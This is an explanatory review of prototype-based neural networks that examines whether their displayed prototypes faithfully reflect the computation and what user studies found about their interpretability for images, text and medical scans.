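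The comparison is the same kind of controller built from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained after the model to rewrite its representations as sums of a few learned directions. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for interpreting ordinary language models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | PRISM alone | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
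| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Average | 40.58 | 43.30 | 40.90 |

The prototype controller improved accuracy by an average of 2.72 points, and the autoencoder controller by 0.32. More than half of the prototype controller's gain came from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Without it, the average would be 1.5 points. Ley and colleagues excluded tests with only two possible answers from the average because neither controller produced consistent gains on them. The comparison also somewhat favours the prototypes, which were trained with the model on 10 billion tokens, while the autoencoder was trained on 10 million.

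The corrections are easy to follow. For example, one question asks what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb giving similar light. Without the controller, PRISM answered "white light". The controller suppressed a prototype for colour and brightness and boosted two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". One training passage near the boosted prototypes explained how a filament turns electricity into heat.

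Ley and colleagues treat such examples as evidence that the prototypes are "causal handles", and they are in the sense that adjusting them changes the answer. But the controller's weights come from the correct answers to other questions and played no part in PRISM's original decision. They identify a change that would have fixed the mistake, but not necessarily its cause. The same correction would work whether PRISM chose "white light" because the colour prototype was too strong or because the transformer had never connected filaments with heat.

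## Whether the displayed prototype shows what the network matched

The interventions above changed vectors, but a person reading a prototype explanation sees a photograph crop or text passage that stands for a vector. A network can therefore depend heavily on its prototypes, as PRISM does, and still give a misleading explanation. This can happen because the display may show the wrong content, or because inputs that look quite different to a person may have vectors that are close together.

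### From a grid cell to a patch of the photograph

ProtoPNet's display enlarges a 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. This treats each cell as summarizing the 32-by-32-pixel block beneath it.

A cell usually depends on far more of the picture than that block. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the set of pixels that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that for most of the encoders used in ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field covers the whole picture. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70%. The score of a cell over a bird's head could therefore depend on the branch under its feet, even though the box would mark only the head.

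They also question whether the grid lines up with the photograph at all. ProtoPNet's last layer receives only the highest of the 49 scores, so swapping the grid's rows and columns would move the heat map to the wrong part of the picture without changing the network's answer. Ordinary convolutional networks don't rearrange positions so drastically, and the middle of the box is probably about right in many cases. But nothing in the computation justifies the size of the box. The box can also be badly misplaced when two distant cells have nearly equal scores, because the smallest box around both may cover most of the picture.

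Displays of V-HMN's local matches have a similar problem. Every block's global read sends information about the whole scene back to each token, so from the second block onwards a token can depend on the whole picture. A stored patch from the last block might show a wheel, while its vector also carries information about the road and the sky.

### PixPNet's correction

Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet, changes both the heat map and the encoder. For the heat map, they wrote an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of each cell, fills that field with the cell's score, and keeps the highest score where fields overlap. The best match then appears as the whole region that could have produced it.

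If the receptive field covered the whole image, the corrected map would colour the picture evenly, so the encoder also needs smaller fields. Carmichael and colleagues got these by cutting off standard image networks at earlier layers. They tried many cut-off points on a subset of ImageNet, looking for fields small enough to show part of an object but large enough to keep the network accurate.

They then compared the corrected map with the enlarged one on the 200 bird species. Their test starts from an image of random pixels and restores the real photograph one pixel at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. It measures the prototype's similarity score after each step. The better the map, the fewer pixels it should take to bring the score back to its original value. The table gives results for five of the ten encoders they tested.

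| Encoder | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, corrected map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG13, earlier cut | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, earlier cut | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG19, earlier cut | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG16, later cut | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, later cut | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

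The corrected map needed fewer pixels than the enlarged map with all ten encoders. In the third row, the enlarged map required restoring practically the whole photograph, although an average cell depends on less than a quarter of it. The enlarged map must therefore have given very low ranks to some of the pixels that mattered.

This measure is harsh, though, because a map can recover most of the score early and still need many more pixels to recover the rest. A second measure averages the score over the whole restoration, roughly as a share of its original value. For the same encoder, this average is 0.94 for the corrected map and 0.80 for the enlarged one, so the enlarged map is inaccurate but far from random.

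PixPNet is less accurate when its receptive fields are small enough to locate a match precisely. In its main results, the version with the smallest field reaches 75.3% accuracy, while ProtoPNet reaches 80.2% with the help of photographs cropped to the bird. PixPNet's most accurate version reaches 81.8%, but its average receptive field covers 100% of the image, so its corrected map can't locate anything. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to parts of an image, but that can only be true of the versions with smaller fields.

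They also checked whether each prototype consistently matched the same body part, using the part labels supplied with the bird photographs. A prototype passed if its region contained the same part in at least 80% of the pictures where that part was visible. With the VGG13 encoder from the first row, 66.9% of prototypes passed with the corrected map and 48.1% with the enlarged one. However, smaller fields made the matches less stable when the researchers added noise to the pictures. The parts inside the region stayed the same 64.2% of the time for the encoder in the last row, but only 45.0% for the one in the first. Carmichael and colleagues call this 19-point decrease marginal, which seems to understate it.

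### Looking inside the receptive field

A receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a score, but a small share of those pixels may account for most of the score. In PixPNet's test with one encoder, a ResNet-18, restoring 4.1% of the pixels recovered the original score, although the average field covered 15.4%. Carmichael and colleagues still do not rank pixels within a field, because they think no such ranking can be verified.

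*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), from a team at Université Paris-Saclay, instead uses saliency methods to find the pixels responsible for a match. One, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. Another, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), passes the similarity score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. The team ran a deletion test, removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the match weakened. Both methods gave more faithful patches than the standard displays of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

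PRP did less well in Carmichael and colleagues' restoration test. For the ResNet-18, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, far fewer than the enlarged map (96.8%) but more than the corrected map (4.1%). For a deeper ResNet-50, it needed all the pixels, slightly more than the enlarged map. A saliency method therefore does not reliably fix the problem for every encoder.

The Paris-Saclay team also compared the displayed patches with outlines of the birds and found that imprecise patches can make a network seem to rely on the background more than it does. This complicates correcting prototypes by hand, which Gerstenberger and colleagues tested. A user who rejects a prototype because its crop shows only leaves may be removing one that responds to the bird. The opposite error, in which the crop shows a bird's head but the prototype responds to the background, is probably more dangerous because users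 have no reason to suspect it.

### Texts that stand for prototypes

Prototype networks for text have no grid to enlarge, but their displays can also depart from the computation. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, examined classifiers that compress a whole text into one vector and compare it with a set of learned prototypes. In most of these, a last layer then computes the score for class $c$ as

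$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{cj} M_j,$$

where $M_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$ and $W_{cj}$ is a learned weight.

They found that the explanations could show the wrong prototype. Two systems, proto-lm and ProtoTEx, present the closest prototypes as the most influential, ignoring the weights by which the network multiplies the similarities. Suppose a text has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two prototypes, with weights of 1 and 3. The contributions are then 0.9 and 1.8, so the display would show the first prototype although the second contributed twice as much. Negative weights make the explanations more confusing, because the network can then choose a class mainly on evidence against the others.

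The displayed text is the other weak point. A freely learned prototype has no text, so these systems show the training text whose vector is nearest, but the computation does not use that vector. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between that vector and the prototype in both systems, on two datasets, and found a gap for every prototype.

How much a gap matters depends on its size. If the displayed text has the vector $S_j$ and the prototype is $p_j$, the triangle inequality gives, for any input $z$,

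$$\big|\,\lVert z - p_j\rVert - \lVert z - S_j\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert p_j - S_j\rVert.$$

When the gap between the prototype and the displayed text is small, the input is almost exactly as far from one as from the other. Koulogeorge and colleagues count any gap as unfaithful, which seems too strict. PRISM's displayed passages also don't coincide with its prototypes, but the gap is usually small, and the word lists it displays come directly from the prototypes.

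Their stronger point is that removing prototypes tests the learned vectors but not the texts that people see. The proto-lm paper had claimed faithfulness because such removals changed the predictions. The removal tests on PRISM have the same limitation, so they can't show whether its displayed passages are good stand-ins for the vectors.

Koulogeorge and colleagues' remedy, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by $W_{cj}M_j$ and forbids negative weights. After training, it also replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded training text, much as ProtoPNet does with image patches. They applied it to three systems built on up to five language models, with tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment. Average accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx.

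Some of the losses in accuracy were large, though the papers describe them as minor. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, ProtoTEx fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with one language model and from 66.7% to 53.0% with another, and 53.0% is close to guessing. Proto-lm's average gain is fragile because more than half of it comes from a single result, which rose from 84.3% to 94.0%.

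ProtoTEx may have suffered because of its similarity measure. According to the paper's appendix, $M_j$ in ProtoTEx is the plain distance, which grows as the text and prototype become less alike. A close prototype can then favour a class only through a negative weight, which Faithful Alignment forbids. If so, the prototype with the largest contribution after the repair could be one that the text hardly resembles. The display would report the computation correctly, but a reader who assumes that "influential" means "similar" would misunderstand it.

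A reader also has to guess what a matching text has in common with the input. The vector summarises the whole text, so two film reviews could match because of their sentiment, subject or length. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is still limited by how well people can interpret the underlying language model.

### A clear zero that counts against "zero"

García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, revisited the design of Li and colleagues, in which a decoder turns each prototype into a picture of a handwritten digit. In one experiment, they filled the memory with random vectors and kept them fixed while training the rest of the network. The network was about as accurate as before, and the decoder turned the random vectors into sharp digits.

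The encoder and decoder were still learning, and the training objective pulled the encoded images towards the prototypes, wherever those were. A sharp picture is therefore no evidence that training found a good prototype, because the rest of the network can adapt to an arbitrary one.

In another experiment, the task was to separate zeros from all other digits. The researchers trained a network with four prototype layers, copied the four prototypes of its deepest layer into a simpler network, froze them and trained the rest. The simpler network was right 99.83% of the time. One of its prototypes decoded into a clear "0", and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros, which the network classified correctly. Yet when the researchers converted the last layer's weights into percentages, 66% of this prototype's weight was on "other digits".

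The arithmetic of the last layer explains how both can be true. It multiplies weights by squared distances, so a smaller number means a closer match. If $d$ is an image's squared distance from the prototype, a split of 66 to 34 means that the prototype changes the score for "zero", relative to the score for "other", by

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.66}{0.34}\right) d \approx 0.66\,d.$$

At a perfect match, $d$ is 0 and the prototype contributes nothing. The further an image is from this picture of a zero, the more strongly the prototype pushes the classification towards "zero". So the network must have classified the twelve nearest images correctly mainly because of their distances from the other three prototypes. A viewer who saw one of these images beside the decoded "0" would conclude that the resemblance had produced the answer, when it had contributed very little.

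García-Cuesta and colleagues conclude that such a prototype can act as a decoy, and they call for training constraints or audits that catch contradictions between pictures and weights. They also call the clear "0" the decisive signal for "other digits", but one weight out of four is not enough evidence for that. They tested only handwritten digits, using a last layer that learns its class connections freely. ProtoPNet starts with a positive weight from each prototype to its own class, which makes this kind of reversal less likely.

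### A bird's head matched to its stomach

A display can show exactly the right region and still mislead, if the network's similarity score does not correspond to a resemblance that a person would recognise. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by changing photographs very slightly. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird species, each with a different encoder. For a correctly classified photograph $x$, they chose a strongly matching prototype, such as a bird's head, and a target area where the match would make no sense. They then searched for noise $\delta$ that solved

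$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{target}}\, g(x+\delta) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{original}}\, g(x+\delta) \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 8/255,$$

where $g$ is the grid of similarity scores for that prototype. The limit means that no colour value changes by more than 8 of its 255 steps, which is too little for a person to notice.

In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the original photograph. In the altered photograph, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking only its classifications would not have revealed the mismatch.

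Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works by trying to move each of the five strongest matches in 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. The method succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The rate for any single match would be lower.

The display correctly showed that the highest score was on the stomach, but that score didn't mean the stomach resembled the prototype. The noise came from a deliberate search with full access to the network, so the success rates don't measure how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches. Hoffmann and colleagues say the result is not overly surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise.

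They also tried adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training pictures. It reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% for the ResNet-18 and 27.0% for the ResNet-34, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy when somebody could still manipulate the explanation for about three photographs in ten.

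### Compression that the display leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to ordinary use because it needs no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the pictures of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves artefacts that people barely see. Similar differences could arise by accident if a dataset's pictures came from different sources.

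After training, they took compressed test pictures of these species, noted the strongest prototype for each, and then gave the network the uncompressed versions. In the examples they show, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same. The highest-ranked prototypes also often differed between the two versions.

These examples cover only a few pictures, but the accuracy figures show the effect was general. The first two columns of results are for networks trained on the partly compressed dataset. The last two are for networks trained on pictures that were each compressed with a probability of 50%, whatever the species.

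| Encoder | Half the species compressed, tested the same way | Same network, tested on clean pictures | Random compression, half the test species compressed | Random compression, tested on clean pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

Half of the species had no compression in either test. If the networks did about equally well on both halves in the first column, their accuracy on the other half must have fallen to between 9% and 18% once the compression artefacts were gone. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as evidence for those species.

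A user could not learn this from the display. It shows two compressed images of birds' heads side by side, and the viewer naturally attributes the match to the plumage. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people can easily spot a bad explanation of a bird photograph, but may not be able to do so with a medical scan, where they might hope to learn something about a disease from the network. A plausible display could then hide the fact that the network had recognised which scanner produced the image.

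Training with random compression largely removes the problem by making the artefacts useless as evidence. Accuracy on clean pictures was less than two points lower than with ordinary training, and the ResNet-18 improved slightly. The scores of the top prototypes also became steadier, though they still varied. This is a much better trade-off than adversarial training offers, but the designer has to know about the artefact beforehand.

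### What a changing top slot means in V-HMN

V-HMN's choice of slot is also sensitive to small changes, in this case random noise. In the stability test described earlier, the top slot for a slightly noisy picture was among the clean picture's top five only about 20% of the time, though its vector stayed similar. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* presents this as a strength, saying that retrieval maps damaged pictures back towards the right part of the memory.

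This argument has some support. Five slots drawn at random from a local bank of 2,500 would include the new top slot only 0.2% of the time, so 20% is far above chance. The average cosine between the old and new top slots was about 0.9 under mild noise and fell to about 0.7 at a noise level of 0.30. If heavy noise makes the choice of slot nearly arbitrary, unrelated slots have a cosine of around 0.7, and 0.9 indicates that the old and new slots are somewhat more alike than unrelated ones. Comparing random pairs of slots would be more reliable, because heavy noise might favour a few unusual slots.

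Switching may also have very little effect on the network's output. Suppose two slots have cosine similarities of 0.600 and 0.599 with the input. V-HMN multiplies these by 16 before the softmax, so their retrieval weights differ by less than 2%. Slight noise can reverse their order while hardly changing the retrieved vector. The designers compared only the top slots, not the retrieved vectors, but their results are compatible with such near-ties.

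The same behaviour is a problem for a person who sees a single stored picture. The display suggests that the network used this particular car, but a slightly grainier copy of the photograph would usually have produced a different car. A designer could group similar slots, and could also repeat the retrieval with a little noise and show only what stays the same.

Even with a group, researchers need to check what its members have in common. The evidence that the old and new slots are alike is the cosine between their vectors, which is the network's own measure. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments show that such a measure can be high when people see little likeness and low when they see a lot. The stability test also doesn't report whether the old and new slots came from the same class. The top local slot often comes from the wrong class on CIFAR-10, so some of these switches could easily be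 from a car to a lorry. To find out whether the two slots give the same explanation, researchers would have to show people both stored pictures and ask them.

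## What studies with people found

Researchers have studied this with people mainly for part-prototype classifiers, the image networks that descend from ProtoPNet. They can ask people whether a prototype shows one recognisable thing, whether it resembles the region the network matched to it, and what they think the network decided, based on the display. The last task, called forward simulation, has right and wrong answers, while the other two usually rely on opinion.

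The intruder test uses a task with a right answer to check whether people can recognise what a prototype responds to. Participants see a set of image patches, all but one of which strongly match the same prototype, and pick the one that doesn't belong. If the prototype responds to one recognisable thing, such as a striped wing, the intruder should stand out. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) recommends this test as more objective than asking people how consistent a prototype looks.

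Ghorbani and colleagues ran an experiment with people on ACE, a method that groups similar image regions into "concepts" after a network has been trained. Participants answered correctly 97% to 99% of the time, but when asked to describe a concept in one word, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

Nauta and Seifert suspect that the test was too easy. If most of the patches show birds' heads and the intruder shows water, anyone can find the intruder, and people could probably still find it if the other patches mixed heads with throats. A harder version could include patches that match the prototype less strongly, or an intruder that matches it slightly.

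### Seven methods on Mechanical Turk

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili asked all three questions about a range of methods. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The pictures showed 200 species of bird, 196 models of car, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. For the two opinion questions, workers had to pass a qualification test without a mistake, and two of every ten items had known answers so that the researchers could exclude careless workers.

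The methods were ACE and six part-prototype classifiers: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW, TesNet and ProtoPool. Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes can change shape, and SPARROW trains its prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope. TesNet keeps the prototypes within a class at right angles to one another, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes.

The researchers replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines of the strongly matching area, because a rectangle could include the bird even when the heat map highlighted the background. Their results therefore apply to a somewhat better display than the original.

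The table shows how often participants accepted a prototype as a good identifying part of the subject, accepted a match as similar, and correctly predicted the network's decision. For the first two measures, participants compared examples from two methods and could choose either, both or neither.

| Method | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Decision predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
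| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

For every method, people accepted most of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches. The gap was largest for ProtoTree and TesNet, whose prototypes were accepted most often. Even when a prototype clearly shows a bird's beak, the network evidently may not match it to other beaks. This agrees with the mismatches Hoffmann and colleagues produced by altering photographs, but the photographs here were ordinary.

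The instructions may have lowered the match figures somewhat. Participants were told to choose the pair whose marked regions were closer, or "both" if both pairs were similar. Someone who found both pairs fairly similar but preferred one might have chosen only that one, and the other would have counted as a failure.

ACE's low score also supports the suspicion about the intruder test. Participants accepted only 31% of ACE's "matches", which were pairs of patches from the same concept. The studies probably used different pictures as well as different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but people can apparently find the intruder in a set even when they would not call two of its other members similar.

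### Predicting the decision from ten prototypes

For the third measure, participants saw the ten prototypes that matched a picture most strongly, along with the matching regions and the relative strength of each match. A number beside each prototype stood for its class. Participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96% of the time with ProtoPNet.

This is a good result for ProtoPNet, but participants may not have needed the pictures. The instructions told them to look at the numbers beside the prototypes, and if eight of the ten were marked 17, that was the obvious answer. A control group that saw only the numbers and match strengths would show how much the pictures contributed. Without one, the result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's tally of evidence, but not that they understand why each prototype matched.

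Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPNet on the bird photographs, the two matched in most decisions, although Soria and colleagues showed that a short list seldom guarantees the class. For ProtoPool, they matched in only 12%. Even 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes gave the same decision as the full set only 39% of the time. Participants' 49% success rate with ProtoPool therefore comes from its easier cases. They had trouble even with these, probably because each prototype came with up to three class numbers.

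Using fewer prototypes shortens a network's explanation but can make the matches worse. On the animal pictures, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with only seven prototypes, one per class. Davoodi and colleagues noticed that the regions it matched looked very little like those prototypes, but they report no participant ratings for this version.

This happens because a classifier only has to tell the classes apart. If a picture of a fox is slightly closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, the network classifies it correctly, even if the matched region looks nothing like that prototype. A person looking at the display would reasonably assume a much stronger resemblance.

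### A smaller study on ImageNet

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in a study with 15 participants. They used ten everyday classes from ImageNet so that participants would not need to know about birds. Participants first guessed the class from its prototypes, and were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree.

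ProtoPNet has an advantage in this game because each of its prototypes belongs to one class. Its prototypes for everyday objects also often show the whole object, as two of the ten for "snowmobile" do, so people can identify the class with little insight into the network. ProtoTree's early prototypes apply to many classes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that its path to "snowmobile" looks more like a path to "airplane" until the last prototype, which shows snow.

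Participants then saw each prototype with its class and judged whether it was useful for identifying that class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as "totally useful (100%)".

These figures may understate how useful the prototypes are. If "100%" means that all 15 participants had to agree, a prototype that each person had a 90% chance of calling useful would pass only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵), assuming independent answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that few prototypes convince everyone than that most are useless.

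### What later networks changed

Both studies tested methods published by 2022. PIP-Net, a part-prototype classifier from 2023, addresses several of the problems they found. It is trained to find the same prototypes in two altered versions of a picture, so the designer can teach it to ignore changes that people ignore. Classes share prototypes, but a prototype can only count in favour of a class. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with up to ten image patches, which makes it easier to see what the prototype responds to.

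"Purity" is an automatic check on these patches. It measures the share of a prototype's top patches that show the body part most common among them. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) reports average purities on the bird photographs of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net scores 0.63 with an older encoder and 0.84 with a newer one.

ProtoTree's low purity may help explain why people accepted 90% of its prototypes but only 35% of its matches. A single crop can show a clear beak while the prototype's other strong matches show wings and feet. But Nauta and Seifert warn that automatic scores based on labelled parts have correlated poorly with what participants do, so purity can't replace a study with people.

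### People who split mixed prototypes

Even PIP-Net's prototypes sometimes combine two concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing. Michalski and colleagues built a system that lets users separate them. A user labels a prototype's patches as concept A, concept B or something else. The system then copies the part of the network that detects the prototype and, with the rest of the network frozen, trains one copy on the A patches and the other on the B patches.

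Fifty-four people recruited through Prolific, another online platform, took part, with 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each participant saw ten prototypes and decided whether each was inconsistent. If it was, they labelled its patches, waited for the system to split it, and judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent. This took six to ten minutes on average.

| Pictures | Called inconsistent | Called more consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on labels |
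|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column shows that people usually agreed with the algorithm, which had chosen the ten prototypes that looked most inconsistent. Because of that selection, the column doesn't show how common mixed prototypes are. Agreement may have been weaker on pets because some prototypes mixed more than two things, which a choice between A and B can't separate.

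The improvement after splitting is encouraging, but participants were judging prototypes they had just called inconsistent and helped to repair, so they probably expected an improvement. The study didn't include a random split for comparison. Participants also didn't predict any of the network's decisions, so it is unknown whether the cleaner prototypes helped them understand those decisions better.

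Automatically splitting ten prototypes left accuracy on the birds unchanged at 84.3%. In a separate test on artificial pictures of birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. So users can probably repair the worst prototypes with little loss of accuracy, but repairing all of them might lower it more.

### Prototypes made by an image generator

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains an ordinary trained classifier without using its training pictures. The method rotates the classifier's internal representation so that each channel responds, as far as possible, to one visual feature. An image generator then produces pictures that strongly activate each channel, and these serve as prototypes. The rotation cancels out in the last layer, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

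Unpaid participants answered an online questionnaire about three ImageNet pictures and three bird pictures. Borycki and colleagues do not say how many people took part. In one task, participants saw two explanations, one built from the network's top predicted classes and the other from random classes, and chose the one that better matched the picture. They chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%.

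The paper gives averages of 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two earlier methods, but the figures for these and ProDG may not be comparable. If single right-or-wrong answers average 59%, their standard deviation must be about 49 points. The paper gives a standard deviation of 15 points for InfoDisent, so it must be describing something else, such as participants' individual averages. The standard deviations for ProDG and EPIC fit single answers.

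When participants ranked the three methods by how well they explained a picture, ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). These differences are small, since an average rank of 2 would mean no preference. The paper describes the difference between ProDG and InfoDisent as significant, but the larger difference between ProDG and EPIC as not significant. This must be a slip, because the test applies the same threshold to every pair.

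It is also unclear whether generated pictures explain a network as well as real ones. Nauta and Seifert cite a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues in which natural pictures helped both experts and lay people predict a network's internal responses better than synthetic ones did. However, the synthetic pictures of the time were much less realistic than those current image generators produce.

### Liking an explanation and using it

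Much of this evidence consists of people's opinions of explanations, which can be a poor guide to how well people use the explanations. In a 2020 study with text and tabular data, Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from a prototype model and then to predict the model's behaviour. Nauta and Seifert report that the ratings did not predict how well participants did on this task.

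Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured both clinicians' opinions and their performance. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a part-prototype model's estimate, and finally with the model's explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of scans in the model's training data.

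| | Without help | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates helped a lot, but the further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. Adding the explanations did produce a small but statistically significant rise in confidence. In a clinic, it would be worrying if explanations made people surer of their answers without improving them.

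Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a small improvement harder to detect. But the explanations always came last, so practice could have produced some of the improvement.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. On average, explanations didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model, but individuals varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some said the explanations helped, and others found them confusing or noticed that the model didn't assess scans the way a clinician would.

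In contrast with Hase and Bansal's result, the clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74). But they gave these ratings after the task, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use this result to decide which staff should see explanations.

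*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* asked two radiologists to score the prototypes themselves, five benign and five malignant, from a ProtoPNet for breast images. They generally found the benign ones more clinically acceptable. A designer can use these scores to identify prototypes that need attention, but they don't show whether the display would help a radiologist catch a mistake.

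Explanations can also be useful without making people more confident. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study with two groups of 25 people, using a program that had learned to drive in a car-racing game. The researchers report that prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures but did not increase their overall confidence. This is probably a better outcome for someone supervising a network than the one among the clinicians.

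### The missing studies of memories and language models

A limited search found no study in which people used the retrieved slots of V-HMN or any other associative-memory network. It also found no such study of PRISM or the Prototype Transformer, the prototype language models of 2026. The evidence that these two models' prototypes are readable comes from inspection by their designers and from other language models that named or scored the prototypes.

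The poor match ratings for part-prototype classifiers probably carry over to V-HMN, at least in part, because V-HMN also compares vectors from a learned encoder and its training doesn't require the matches to look right to a person. Its local slots may be even harder to judge, because each query starts from a neighbourhood only 12 pixels wide on small images. The global slots represent whole pictures, which people can recognise more easily, but these slots had less effect on V-HMN's decisions.

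Participants predicted ProtoPNet's decisions with 96% accuracy, but they probably wouldn't do as well with V-HMN. They could follow ProtoPNet because each prototype counted mainly towards one class. V-HMN doesn't add up evidence for each class in this way, and its top slot often comes from the wrong class even when its decision is correct. The 49% accuracy for ProtoPool may be a better guide to how well people would predict V-HMN's decisions, since ProtoPool's prototypes don't indicate a single class either.

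Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) built DisParQ, a closer relative of the slot memory, on a frozen image transformer. It has a bank of 1,024 learned prototypes, assigns each location in a picture to exactly one of them, and uses at most 16 per picture. They report that its concepts are more consistent across images than concepts learned with the help of language, and that a user study confirmed this. The result suggests that people can make sense of a large shared bank. But V-HMN spreads each read over thousands of slots, so its retrievals will probably be harder to interpret than DisParQ's single assignments.

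PRISM is more like ProtoPNet in that its prototypes add up to a score for each possible next word. People might well be able to follow that sum if only a few prototypes mattered. They could also use each prototype's list of favoured words, which is easier to read than an image patch. Judging whether two passages match could be harder, since nothing marks the feature they share.

Hase and Bansal's study shows that such a test is feasible with text. Their prototypes, which were whole training examples, helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. For PRISM, researchers could show people a passage and its active prototypes and ask which word the model would produce next. They would need a comparison group that saw only the passage, because people can often guess the next word of a children's story without any explanation. The most informative cases would be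 those where the model produces a word that people don't expect.

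## How prototypes compare with attention maps and saliency maps

Suppose a network identifies the bird in a photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker. An attention map might show that the token over the bird's head drew most of its information from the tokens over its beak and neck. A saliency map might score the red feathers highest. A prototype display might pair the head with a stored crop of another woodpecker's head. All three could be accurate at once, because the attention map shows where information came from, the saliency map shows which inputs mattered, and the prototype display shows which stored pattern the input resembled.

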